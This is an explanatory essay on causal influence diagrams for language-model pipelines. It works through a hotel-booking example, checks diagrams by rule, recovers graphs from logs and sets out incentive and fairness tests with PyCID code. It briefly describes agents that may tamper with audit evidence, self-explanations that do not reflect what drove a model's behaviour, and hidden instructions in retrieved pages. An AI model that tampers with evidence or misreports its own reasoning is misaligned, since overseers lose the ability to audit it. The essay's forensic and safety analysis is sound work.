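An assistant that sends a request through several language-model calls is a pipeline, in which the output of one model call, tool or data store is the input of another. Each call is a separate decision that can use only the information in its own prompt. A single decision node for the whole assistant would hide what information each call has. In a short forum post, Brian Muhia (2023) pointed out that anyone who chains model calls creates a causal graph, even if they never draw it.

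The post accompanies a notebook that Muhia wrote for a verification hackathon. The notebook uses causal influence diagrams to represent the data flow behind a user's request, with a node I for the intention and a node C for the context. It uses example diagrams to explain and fix risky designs. The post is a few paragraphs long and reports no experiments. Its most specific part is a set of rules that a computer can use to accept or reject a diagram.

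*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* includes an earlier diagram of this kind, which represents a proposal by Eric Drexler. Drexler argued that the main safety concern comes from large collections of AI services rather than from a single agent. One service might supply a model of the world, another might plan and a third might decide. In the diagram, each service has its own decision and utility nodes, and one service's output can be another's input. According to the paper, the overall system does not fit naturally into a view built around agents, although it can be treated as a collection of them.

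Programmers have also developed similar graphs for systems of language-model calls. *Language Model Cascades* (2022) describes chained calls as a probabilistic program whose variables are strings. For example, a simple question-answering program defines a joint probability distribution over a question, a thought and an answer. *What makes prompts a graph* (2026) traces the tools that followed from AI Chains, an early system in which people composed chains of calls by hand. These tools include a visual editor and LangGraph, a software library announced in January 2024. Some later systems search for a good graph automatically. All these graphs show which calls supply input to which others, but like other flow charts, they omit the score.

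### A hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Book me a cheap room in Leeds on Friday. I'm bringing the dog." The assistant also has the user's saved budget, which is the context here. It handles the request as follows:

1. The planner, a model call, reads the request and the budget and fills in a hotel site's search form. The form accepts only a town and a date.
2. The retriever, which is ordinary code, submits the form and downloads the pages of ten hotels.
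3. The summariser, a second model call, condenses the ten pages into a paragraph.
4. A third model call reads the request, the budget and the summary, and calls a tool that books one of the hotels.
5. The user rates the result.

With the parents on the left, the diagram looks like this:

```
intention                                  --->  request
request, context                           ....> [search form]
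search form, hotel facts                   --->  hotel pages
hotel pages                                ....> [summary]
request, context, summary                  ....> [booking]
intention, context, hotel facts, booking   --->  {rating}
```

"Hotel facts" are the real prices and pet policies. No model call observes them directly, and none observes the intention. The hotel pages are a chance node because the retriever is fixed code. The three model outputs are decision nodes on the assumption that the company keeps adjusting the prompts or the models until ratings improve. The rating comes too late to influence this booking, so it has no link to any decision.

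The fault is in the fourth line. The summariser doesn't receive the request, so it reports what hotel summaries usually contain, such as prices, stars and distance from the station. The booking model's prompt mentions the dog, but the summaries don't show which hotels accept dogs. If three of the ten hotels do, and pet policy is unrelated to price, the cheapest room will be suitable 30 per cent of the time. Someone who reads only the last prompt will find the full request there and may blame the booking model.

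Drexler's services suggest a second explanation for the same failure. The company may have bought the summariser from a supplier that trained it on readers' preference for short paragraphs. In that case the summariser needs its own utility node, and it may leave out the dogs even if it receives the request. In a diagram with a single shared rating, the best summariser would mention the dogs, but that diagram is only right if somebody has tuned the summariser on the success of the booking.

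### Checking the diagram by rule

Muhia wrote the rules as an answer-set program, a list of facts and rules for which a solver seeks a set of conclusions that satisfies them all. If such a set exists, the diagram has "intent consistency". Otherwise, Muhia calls it "incorrect". The idea comes from biology, where researchers used such programs to compare a graph of influences in a cell with experimental measurements. Muhia's rules compare the diagram with what the post calls "our expectations and intuitions" instead of measurements.

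The program in the note *Answer Set Programming for Automated Verification of Intent Consistency* finds all paths between nodes, lists the decision nodes reachable from I, and rejects the diagram unless every decision node has direct links from both I and C. The accompanying prose requires only the link from I, so the code is stricter.

The prose also calls I "the input node", which fits the request better than the intention. With I as the request, the faulty pipeline becomes these facts:

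```
decision("form").           decision("summary").    decision("booking").
link("I","form").           link("C","form").
link("form","pages").       link("pages","summary").
link("summary","booking").  link("I","booking").    link("C","booking").
```

The solver, clingo, finds the program unsatisfiable because the summary has no direct link from I or C. The engineer can paste the request into the summariser's prompt and add the fact `link("I","summary")`. The summariser can then report which hotels accept dogs, and the booking model can choose the cheapest of them.

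The repaired pipeline works, but it still fails the check because the summary has no link from C. The summariser does not need the budget, since the booking model can compare the prices in the summary with the budget. Adding link("C","summary") makes the program satisfiable without improving the bookings. The first repair would have satisfied the prose version of the rule.

The code has some practical weaknesses too. When a diagram fails, clingo reports only the failure, without naming the node that caused it. It also prints no conclusions, so the list of decision nodes that I reaches by some path is missing exactly when it would help. An engineer can fix both problems by replacing each prohibition with a rule that records the gap, such as:

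```
missing("I",D) :- decision(D), not direct_link("I",D).
```

The solver will then list every gap, and the engineer has to decide which ones are faults. Another weakness is that Muhia's encoding includes the utility nodes but none of the rules refers to them, so a pipeline scored only on the length of its summaries could pass.

### Sound designs that fail and faulty ones that pass

The planner could also repair the hotel pipeline by writing an instruction for the summariser along with the search form: "For each hotel, give the price and whether it accepts dogs." The summariser would then have everything it needs without seeing the request. A designer may prefer this version because the summariser reads pages written by strangers, some of which may contain hidden instructions, and it cannot leak personal details it never received. The design breaks Muhia's rules because the user's wishes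 reach the summary only through an intermediate step.

Designs like this are common. *QUIVER* (2026), which studies how small changes spread through pipelines, gives an example with five steps: Rewriter, Signal Analysis, Discovery, Planner and Composer. The Composer writes the result using only the outputs of Discovery and the Planner. Because there is no direct link from the user's query to the Composer, the pipeline would fail Muhia's check even if it worked well.

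A rule that required a path from I, rather than a direct link, would accept the new design. It would also accept the original faulty pipeline, in which a path runs from the request through the search form and the hotel pages to the summary. The search form has fields for a town and a date but none for a dog, so that part of the request is lost. The graph shows that some influence can pass along an arrow, but not what the influence is about. *QUIVER* assigns a type to every node's output. If the modeller writes "one town, one date" beside the search form, a reader can see what will be lost there, although the path rule would still accept the diagram.

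Even a direct link means only that the information is available. Suppose the summariser's prompt contains the request, but the model instead follows the instructions above it to report price and star rating. The diagram is the same as for a summariser that takes the dog in the request into account, so this summariser passes too.

*Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow* (2026) gives a way to put a number on reliance when the model's token probabilities are available. Tokens are the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. For claim i in the output and source passage j, the score is

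r_ij = (1/|T_i|) Σ_k [log p(t_k | P, S_j, t_<k) − log p(t_k | P, S̃_j, t_<k)],

where T_i indexes the claim's tokens t_k, t_<k are the tokens before t_k, P is the prompt, S_j is the passage and S̃_j is a fixed control passage put in its place. If the real passage makes each token of "dogs welcome" four times as probable as the control does, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. A score near zero means that swapping the passage hardly affected the claim. The same calculation would work with the user's request as the passage. Other tests replay a pipeline with one part altered.

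Another problem arises if I really does stand for the intention, because an intention can reach a model only through text such as the request. If the diagram has separate nodes for intention and request, as the hotel diagram does, every real pipeline fails the rule. If the modeller labels the request "I" instead, a request that never mentions the dog will pass as long as its text reaches every decision, because the solver has access only to the label.

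A node for the intention is still useful for stating what the pipeline should achieve. Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman (2026) use unobserved quantities in a similar way in *Graphical-Probabilistic Modeling of Generative Flows in LLM-Native Software Systems*. In one of their examples, a model reads a piece of code and describes its purpose, and a second call judges whether this description matches a reference description. The reference affects the judgement but is not an input to the first model. They can then require, for instance, that the two descriptions match with probability at least 1 − ε on benchmark data. The corresponding requirement for the hotel pipeline would be about the probability that the booked room suits the user. An unsuitable room would count as a failure even if it exactly matched a badly worded request.

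The check also assumes that a missing link means no direct influence. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes a case in which this assumption is wrong. Before a model continues a text, it converts the text into a numerical encoding. A pipeline runs faster if it stores the encodings from one call and reuses them in the next, but the encoding of a text may contain traces of the messages that came before it. If the summariser reused an encoding of the hotel pages that an earlier call had computed after the request, it could receive traces of the request even though its prompt appears to contain only the pages. The modeller should then draw the stored encoding as a node, with an arrow from the request.

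### Getting the graph from a log

In the hotel pipeline, an engineer can find the information links by reading the prompt templates. This is harder with an agent that runs in a loop, where a model chooses each next step and the software adds the result to one growing conversation. Every step can then depend on every earlier one. With 50 steps, there are 1,225 possible arrows and hardly any can be left out, so the diagram rules out very little. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) compares this to data engineering, which moved from scripts and manual handoffs to explicit dependency graphs because hidden dependencies became unmanageable. It proposes building AI workflows as explicit graphs from the start. Someone explaining an existing system must recover the graph from its logs.

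Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose but have not built an architecture for doing this after a group of AI agents has caused harm. They assume that the agents may have tampered with the evidence, so recorders outside the agents' control log every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegation of a task. Entries in each channel are numbered consecutively, so investigators can tell that one is missing if, for example, entry 43 follows entry 41.

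The software turns these entries into a typed graph. Its nodes are the people or organisations responsible, the agents, model calls, pieces of context, tool calls, memory cells, messages and other products. Each arrow has a label for the kind of influence: delegated, contextualized, emitted, invoked, wrote or read. To limit the number of arrows, the software treats everything that arrived from one source at one time as a single piece of context. In the hotel example, each web page would be one piece. The software then looks for overlaps in wording or meaning and, if investigators have access to the model's internals, for signs of which pieces the model attended to. These steps only suggest possible causes, so investigators have to remove a suspected cause and replay the run before claiming that it had an effect.

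An agent's account of its own reasoning gets a node but no causal arrows, unless a later step reads it. Sardianos and colleagues cite evidence that such accounts do not track what actually determines a model's behaviour. If the booking model writes, "I chose this hotel because of its reviews", that sentence does not justify an arrow from the reviews to the booking. Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman do draw an arrow from a model's written "thought" to the action that follows, because the model generates the action with that text as input. The modeller should draw an information link from the text to any call that receives it, but not the influences that the text describes.

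The HANSARD graph can also expose a kind of redundancy that hides responsibility. Suppose two agents independently pass on the same false claim, and either would have been enough to cause a harmful purchase. Removing one of them changes nothing, so neither seems to be to blame. Let v(S) be the reduction in the probability of harm when investigators suppress a set S of agents, and let A be the set of all agents. The proposed measure is

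ρ = (v(A) − Σ_a v({a})) / v(A).

Here v is 0 for each agent alone and 1 for both together, so ρ is 1. For three agents in a chain, each of which could have prevented the harm, ρ is (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A warning based only on the graph's shape needs no replays, but it also goes off when engineers have added a second agent just as a backup. Sardianos and colleagues say that neither the measure nor the warning has been calibrated.

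Some tools already produce graphs from ordinary logs. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues), demonstrated at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses a language model to extract agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and humans from a log, along with relations such as "consumed by", "produces" and "next". For long logs, it processes overlapping sections and merges the results. Clicking on a node or arrow opens the lines of the log that support it, which makes an invented step easy to spot. However, "next" records only order, so copying those arrows into a causal influence diagram would be wrong without further evidence that the later step relied on the earlier one.

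*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) separates arrows that show the order of steps from arrows that show dependency. In one example, an agent reads a price, reserves a room and confirms the booking. If the price changes before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step happened in the right order. The log records that order but not that the confirmation relied on the price. Zhao therefore grades each dependency arrow by how it is known. An arrow is "observed" if the log shows access to the same resource, "declared" if engineers added logging to record it, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption, such as that every step used all the earlier ones. Even an observed arrow proves only shared access. In one of the datasets, each important change to a database gets an arrow from every earlier read, because the log does not show which read the agent used.

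Zhao then tested whether arrows recovered in this way help to predict which runs will fail, using six collections of logs. Zhao compared the recovered graphs with rewired ones, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but chosen at random. Zhao measured accuracy as the probability that the predictor rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one. On a set of customer-service tasks, accuracy was 0.619 using only the size of the run, 0.665 with the recovered arrows and 0.654 with the rewired ones. Averaged over all six collections, the recovered arrows did no better than the rewired ones, with a difference of −0.0003. The predictor used only four summary numbers from each graph, two of which the rewiring could not change, so the test could have missed a real difference. Still, a plausible-looking graph may help to predict failures because of how many arrows it has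 rather than where they point.

### What a design shows and what a run shows

A graph drawn from the design includes steps that may not happen in a particular run. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) describes arrows that are active only under conditions that depend on the user's query and on what has happened so far. For example, the hotel assistant might have a branch that asks the user a question when the request is unclear. The design graph includes this branch, but a log of a clear request does not. If the branch runs for one request in a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that it appears in none of 100 independent logs. An arrow missing from a log is therefore much weaker evidence that there is no direct effect than an arrow missing from a well-made design graph, which rules out a direct effect in every run. Only the design graph can show the intention and the reason for the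 score, since no software component records them.

An extreme version of this approach builds the graph from permissions alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) considers an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can send each other messages. Messaging gives arrows in both directions, because an agent that hands out a task may be influenced by the reply. The graph keeps only the arrows whose potential reach exceeds a threshold set by the organisation. Parisel stresses that an arrow is not evidence that any data moved, but such a graph can reveal routes that nobody intended. If the booking model may write to a file of notes that the planner reads, one user's booking could affect the next user's search. The hotel diagram has no such arrow because it covers a single request.

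A log can show what the designers did not know or did not write down, such as that the summariser timed out and the booking model received an empty paragraph, or that an update had removed the request from a prompt. It also records how many times a loop ran. Each log needs a record of the versions in use, because the same arrows may stand for different behaviour after the model or a prompt changes. *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow* therefore compares runs only under a recorded configuration of the retriever, prompts and evaluator.

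A modeller has to take care with loops when turning a log into a diagram. Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman draw one representative run at a time and number the copies of each repeated variable. In their example, a tool that diagnoses computer failures looks up one past incident in detail and then names the culprit. The graph's shape fixes the decision to stop after one lookup, so a reader cannot see what that decision depended on. A modeller can show this by drawing as many lookups as the software allows and letting each take the value "none". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* notes that software can also avoid loops by refusing to visit the same component twice, but that would change the system itself, which could no longer look up a second incident.

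It helps to draw the design graph first and then compare it with logs. If the logs show a confirmed influence that has no arrow in the graph, either the graph or the software is wrong. An arrow in the graph that never appears in the logs may belong to a rare branch or to a link that someone removed.

### Joining diagrams of separate parts

Large pipelines reuse components, so it would be convenient to draw the summariser once and attach the drawing wherever it is needed. A structural causal influence model makes this awkward because it requires probabilities for every input, including the documents the summariser will receive in future products. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) allows some inputs to remain open, with no probabilities or function attached. Two models can be joined at a shared variable, called a bridge, if it is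 an open input of one of them. The paper also lets the available choices depend on what the system observes, so the booking model could be restricted to choosing a hotel named in the summary.

The modeller can sometimes also work out the best policies for each part separately. Benthall and Lujan prove that this is possible if the bridge variables are d-separated from the second part's utility, given the second part's decisions and everything those decisions observe. The modeller can then solve the second part for each bridge value and use the results to solve the first. With 1,000 possible policies in each part and ten possible bridge values, the modeller checks about 11,000 combinations instead of a million.

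A bridge may need more variables than expected. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods, and savings connect the two. If the consumer also gets used to a high standard of living, first-period spending directly affects satisfaction in the second period, so the bridge must include both savings and first-period spending.

The hotel pipeline fails the condition when cut between the summary and the booking. The hotel facts affect both the pages in the first part and the rating in the second, and the booking model cannot observe them. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but here the two parts do depend on each other. If the summariser mentions dogs only when a hotel welcomes them, the best booking model will assume that a hotel doesn't allow dogs when its summary omits them. If the company switches to a summariser that mentions dogs only when a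 hotel bans them, the same omission means that dogs are welcome, and the booking model has to change even though its own inputs and score look the same in the diagram.

Benthall and Lujan's results so far cover only a single agent. They apply to the hotel pipeline if all three model calls share the user's rating as their score, but not if the summariser has its own score, as each of Drexler's services does.

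## Working out which inputs can change the output

An information link means that a decision can depend on an input, but the system may have no reason to use it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give a procedure for narrowing down the useful inputs from the graph alone. It also finds variables that the system never observes but that can still change its decision. For a diagram with one decision D, the steps are:

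1. List the observations, which are the nodes with information links into D. The usual symbol for this set is Pa^D, for "parents of D".
2. For each observation X, check whether D and the other observations d-separate X from U^D, the utility nodes downstream of D. In symbols, the condition is X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}. If it holds, X is non-requisite, and some best policy ignores it. Otherwise, X is a requisite observation.
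3. Delete the information links from all non-requisite observations. What remains is the minimal reduction.
4. In the minimal reduction, look for directed paths that end at D. If no such path starts at a variable, some best policy makes the same decisions however that variable is changed.

Step 2 treats the other observations as known because two inputs can be useless separately but useful together. Suppose a predictor receives a student's encrypted exam result and the key to decrypt it. The key has no correlation with the result, so an engineer who screened inputs by correlation would discard it. In the graph, the encrypted message is a collider between the key and the result. Because the predictor observes the message, the path from the key to the score is open and the key is requisite.

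### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply the procedure to a university that predicts applicants' grades in order to decide whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. With the parents on the left, the diagram is:

```
race                ---> school
school              ---> education
education           ---> grade
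school, gender      ....> [prediction]
grade, prediction   ---> {accuracy}
```

The predictor takes the applicant's school and gender as inputs. In this invented population, race affects which school people attend, but gender affects neither their school nor their grades.

The path school → education → grade → accuracy is open because neither education nor grade is known, so school is requisite. The direct path from gender through the prediction is closed because step 2 treats the prediction as known. The prediction is also a collider between gender and school, so knowing it opens a connection between them, but that path is blocked at school, which is also known. Gender is therefore non-requisite, and the minimal reduction removes its link to the prediction. Only school and race still have directed paths to the prediction.

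Suppose two racial groups are the same size. In group 1, 80 per cent of applicants attend school A and the rest attend school B, while in group 2, 20 per cent attend A and the rest attend B. The chance of a high grade is 0.7 for applicants from A and 0.4 for those from B, and the predictor scores a point for each correct prediction of "high" or "low". The best policy is to predict "high" for A and "low" for B, which averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 points. If the predictor doesn't have the school as an input, its best policy is to predict "high" for everyone, which averages 0.55.

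### Two ways for a variable to matter

The value of information of a variable is the best average score the system can reach when it observes the variable, minus the best it can reach when it doesn't. For the school, this is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. To test a variable that has no information link, one adds the link and repeats step 2. This works only for variables that are not downstream of the decision, because a link from a downstream variable would create a loop.

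Race has no value of information while the predictor sees the school, because knowing the school blocks the only path from race to the grade. If the university hides the school, race becomes useful. Members of group 1 get a high grade with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, and members of group 2 with probability 0.46. A predictor that knew race would predict "high" for group 1 and "low" for group 2. Its average accuracy would be (0.64 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.59, which is 0.04 higher than without race.

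A response incentive concerns which variables change the decision, rather than which ones the system would gain from knowing. A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value x changes the decision under some setting ε of all the noise. In symbols, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε), where D_x is the decision after X has been set to x. X has a response incentive if every best policy responds to it.

Race has a response incentive when the school is visible, even though knowing race would be worth nothing. Suppose each applicant's school depends on race and a random whole number from 1 to 10. Applicants in group 1 attend A if their number is 8 or less, and those in group 2 if it is 2 or less. The 60 per cent of applicants with numbers from 3 to 8 would have gone to the other school, and received the other prediction, if their race had been different. The attendance figures alone don't determine this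 share, but every function that fits them gives one between 60 and 100 per cent.

Hiding the school reverses both results:

| | School visible | School hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Value of also knowing race | 0 | 0.04 |
| Share of predictions that change if race changes | at least 60% | 0% |

In other systems a response incentive is desirable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which designers want an AI system to respond to. If the graph admits no response incentive on the button, at least one best policy ignores it.

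### Sound and complete tests

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), explains two standards for tests of this kind. A test is sound if anything it rules out is absent from every model with the same graph. It is complete if it rules out everything that can be ruled out from the graph alone, so anything it doesn't rule out is present in at least one model with that graph.

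Everitt and colleagues prove that their tests for value of information and response incentives are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Soundness for value of information was already established and follows from d-separation. To prove completeness, they construct a model in which the requisite variable is useful. In the simplest case, the variable is a coin toss whose result passes unchanged along the open path, and the system earns a point if its decision matches the coin. It scores 1 if it observes the coin and 0.5 on average otherwise.

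A requisite input is useful in some model, but not necessarily in every model. Suppose the chance of a high grade is 0.7 from school A and 0.6 from school B. The school carries information about the grade, but the best answer is "high" for both schools, so the average score is 0.65 with or without it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an attempted completeness proof from 1999 wrongly assumed that an input must be useful if the score depends on it.

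### What the tests say about fairness

A decision is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as race, if changing a person's attribute would not have changed the decision about them. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. An older graphical test checks only whether unfairness is possible, which it is when the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. Both race and gender are ancestors of the prediction, but only race has a response incentive. A predictor could still discriminate by gender, but doing so wouldn't make it more accurate.

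The university cannot solve the problem by withholding race, since the predictor never had it. Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the school instead, which lowers accuracy by ten percentage points in the numerical example. Value of information analysis then shows that leaks are a risk, because if the predictor could infer race from a home address, its best policy would be to answer "high" for everyone in group 1 and for nobody in group 2.

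*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) studies a different problem, in which a predictor adds to a disparity in its training data. The added disparity is the gap between two groups' average predictions minus the gap between their average true outcomes. In the grade example, 64 per cent of group 1 and 46 per cent of group 2 get high grades, a gap of 18 points. The best predictor that uses the school as an input predicts "high" for 80 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2, a gap of 60 points. The predictor has therefore introduced 42 points of disparity.

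The all-or-nothing score causes this increase. Under squared error, where the system loses (prediction − outcome)² points, the best policy is to predict the probability of a high grade, 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. The average predictions are then 0.64 and 0.46, exactly the true rates. Ashurst and colleagues prove a general version for scores that reward predicting the expected outcome. Under such a score, the graph allows every best predictor to widen the gap only if three things hold:

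- some requisite input carries information about the sensitive attribute;
- the attribute is not itself an input;
- the graph allows the attribute to have value of information.

Race fails the last condition while the school is visible.

In another of their examples, all three conditions hold. A model predicts who will pass the final exam of a music course, using only an initial test. Men and women have the same musical aptitude and pass the final exam at the same rate, but 10 per cent of women with high aptitude fail the initial test, while all men with high aptitude pass it. The predictor that minimises squared error gives women an average prediction of 0.48 and men 0.52. Adding gender as an input lets the predictor correct for the biased test, and both averages become 0.50. The prediction for women who failed the initial test rises from 0.10 to about 0.14. The prediction for women who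 passed it falls from 0.905 to 0.903, which they may consider unfair.

Adding a sensitive attribute can reduce one kind of unfairness but create another. If the grade predictor were given race but not the school, it would minimise squared error by predicting 0.64 for group 1 and 0.46 for group 2. These predictions would not widen the existing gap, but every applicant's prediction would change if their race changed. The designer has to decide which kind of fairness matters before the diagram can be useful.

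Ashurst and colleagues also warn that a path can look legitimate and still carry bias. In their example, a model learns to imitate human reviewers who score applicants with degrees in mathematics or statistics. The reviewers give 5 points for either degree, but add a point for men and deduct one for women. If 80 per cent of the mathematicians are men and 80 per cent of the statisticians are women, a model given only the degree scores mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The path from degree to score then carries part of the reviewers' bias against women.

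### Running the tests with PyCID

Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, describe a Python library that automates these tests. The user lists the arrows and names the decision and utility nodes. The library treats all other nodes as chance nodes and arrows into the decision as information links. The grade example looks like this:

```
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("Race", "School"), ("School", "Education"),
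     ("Education", "Grade"), ("Grade", "Accuracy"),
     ("School", "Prediction"), ("Gender", "Prediction"),
     ("Prediction", "Accuracy")],
    decisions=["Prediction"], utilities=["Accuracy"])

pycid.admits_voi_list(cid, "Prediction")
pycid.admits_ri_list(cid, "Prediction")
```

The second-to-last line lists the variables that may have value of information, which are school, education and grade. The last line lists those that may have a response incentive, which are race and school. After `cid.remove_edge("School", "Prediction")`, the second list is empty.

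To get scores as well, the user supplies the probabilities:

```
cid.add_cpds(
    Race=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    Gender=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    School=lambda race: pycid.bernoulli(0.8 if race else 0.2),
    Education=lambda school: school,
    Grade=lambda education: pycid.bernoulli(0.7 if education else 0.4),
    Prediction=[0, 1],
    Accuracy=lambda grade, prediction: int(grade == prediction))
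```

Here 1 stands for group 1, school A and a high grade. The library can now search for a best policy and calculate the value of information as a number. Education is in the first list, but its value in this model is zero once the predictor has the school as an input, because each school provides only one level of education. Having the true grade in advance would have a value of 0.35, the difference between a perfect score and 0.65.

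The 2021 paper covers version 0.2.6 of PyCID. Causal Incentives' package page, *PyCID*, reports that version 0.8 removed several methods for analysing games, so old code for diagrams with several players may need changes. GitPedia's *Pycid* lists version 0.8.2, from September 2023, as the latest release.

### Systems that make several decisions

The hotel assistant makes three decisions: the search form, the summary and the booking. With several decisions, whether one input is useful can depend on whether another is. An input may look requisite for one call only because it helps predict what a later call will do. If the later call doesn't need the information it bases its choice on, the earlier call may not need the input either.

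van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, handle this by deleting one non-requisite link at a time and repeating the test until no such link is left. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. They prove that this test is complete for inputs that are chance nodes, provided the diagram is soluble. A diagram is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order such that the best rule for each one can be found without knowing which rules the earlier ones followed.

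The proof excludes links that let a decision observe an earlier decision. Suppose two decisions jointly determine the score, and the later one observes the earlier. The link is requisite, but it has no value if the earlier decision has no inputs of its own. An optimal policy can fix the earlier choice in advance and choose the later one to match.

A diagram is soluble if each decision observes all earlier decisions and everything they observed. An agent that works in a single growing conversation meets this condition, as long as the software never shortens the conversation. The hotel assistant's diagram is not soluble, because the booking model receives the summary but not the pages it was made from, so its best rule depends on the summariser's rule for what to leave out.

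The formal check adds a node for each decision's rule, with an arrow from the rule to the decision. The summary is then a collider, with arrows coming in from the summariser's rule and the hotel pages. The booking model receives the summary, and conditioning on it opens a path from the summariser's rule through the hotel pages and the hotel facts to the rating. Putting the booking first in the order doesn't help, because the booking rule affects the rating through the booking, which the summariser cannot observe.

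For diagrams that are not soluble, a sound 2020 test by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim rules out some inputs, but nobody knows whether it is complete. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that one of its conditions is necessary. In one of their small examples, which resembles the summariser and the booking model, the first decision can copy a coin toss, and the second must match the coin but cannot see it. Observing the first decision raises the best average score from 0.5 to 1. No earlier test could settle whether an observation could be useful in that graph.

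The remaining conditions are harder to settle because decisions can pass information in unexpected ways. In one graph that Carey analyses, a later decision can recover a missing input by combining two other decisions it observes. The input is then useless, even though open paths suggest it could be useful.

Carey also offers a shortcut that works for any number of decisions. The modeller picks one decision, redraws all the others as chance nodes and applies the single-decision test. If this rules out a response incentive, the original diagram has none at that decision, whatever policies the other decisions follow. If the test allows a response incentive, there may still be none under some of those policies. For example, a booking model can do better by responding to a summary that reports which hotels accept dogs, but not to one that is always blank, and the graph is the same in both cases.

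The same redrawing helps a modeller look for missing inputs. Suppose the modeller adds a link from the request to the summary in the hotel diagram. The path from the request back to the user's intention and on to the rating is open, so the request may be worth giving to the summariser. Leaving out this link led to bookings at hotels that don't accept dogs. The saved budget also passes the test, because it affects the rating directly, although the summariser doesn't need it. Muhia's rule would require both links, whereas the graphical test shows only that the modeller can't rule out either one without further information.

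### How well the best policy predicts a trained system

All these results are about best policies, and trained systems often fall short of them. If women happened to get better grades in a small training set, a predictor might learn to use gender even though gender is non-requisite. The theorem guarantees that some best policy ignores gender, but training may not find such a policy.

A model's limited ability to process information causes another mismatch. Suppose the booking model receives all ten hotel pages as well as the summary. The summary contains nothing that isn't on the pages, so it is non-requisite. But a model that overlooks details in long texts may rely on the summary, and its bookings may get worse if an engineer removes it. This is a serious problem for diagrams of language-model pipelines, where many steps exist only to make information easier for the next call to use.

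One reply is that better systems should come closer to the best policy. Some theoretical results support a related claim, that capable systems must learn how their environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, proves that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly, meaning that it continues to do well when interventions change its environment, must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. The result holds regardless of how the agent was trained or built.

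*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, proves that if an agent can pursue a wide range of goals over many steps, its policy encodes the information needed to simulate its environment. The paper also provides algorithms for extracting that information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random.

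These results make it less likely that a very capable agent would miss a useful input because it didn't understand its environment. They offer less support for diagrams of simple predictors. If school B improved its teaching, a frozen grade predictor would keep favouring applicants from school A, so it is not robust in the sense the theorem requires. The 2025 paper also shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results can act optimally without a world model. A predictor that makes one judgement at a time is such an agent, and the single-decision tests fit this kind of system best.

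Carey raises further doubts about using the 2024 theorem in practice. Real systems cannot adapt to every possible change, so they may lack a full causal model. If they have one, it may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read it. The theorem also covers only knowledge about interventions, whereas a response incentive depends on what would have happened to the same individual. In the grade example, the share of changed predictions could be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent, even with perfect knowledge of how race affects school attendance.

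### Strength and missing arrows

The graphical tests don't measure how strong an incentive is. If the chance of a high grade were 0.51 from school A and 0.49 from school B, the graph would be the same, but the value of knowing the school would fall from 0.10 to 0.01. Ashurst and colleagues used PyCID to generate random six-node models that met their graphical conditions, then checked how often the possible effect was more than negligible. The introduced gap was more than 0.01 in 20 per cent of 1,000 models with all-or-nothing scoring, and in 16 per cent of another 1,000 with scores that reward predicting the expected outcome. Random models may not resemble real systems, but these results are a reason not to assume that an effect is likely because the graph allows it.

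Carey suggests it might be possible to prove that incentives are almost always present when the graph allows them, as statistical dependence is between d-connected variables. Such a result seems unlikely for value of information when the system chooses from a short list of options. In the grade example, knowing the school has no value whenever the chance of a high grade is above one half at both schools, which covers a wide range of probabilities. A modeller who needs to know how strong an effect is has to supply the probabilities or measure the effect by changing the input in a test.

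The conclusions also depend on having the right graph. If women chose courses with more generous marking, the diagram would need an arrow from gender to grade. That arrow would open a path from gender to accuracy and make gender requisite. Adding arrows between nodes other than the decision can make more inputs requisite, but never fewer. A cautious modeller should therefore draw every such arrow that might exist and see which inputs the test still rules out. Information links need separate treatment because adding one can make another input redundant, as the link from school does for race.

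Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the causal structure because they chose the system's inputs and its objective. This reply works for the links into a decision and the definition of the score, but not for facts about the world, such as whether gender affects grades. According to Carey, the tests are most useful when experts know what affects what but not by how much. Experts who know too little can't draw the graph, while those with plentiful experimental data can often calculate a property such as counterfactual fairness directly, without the graphical test.

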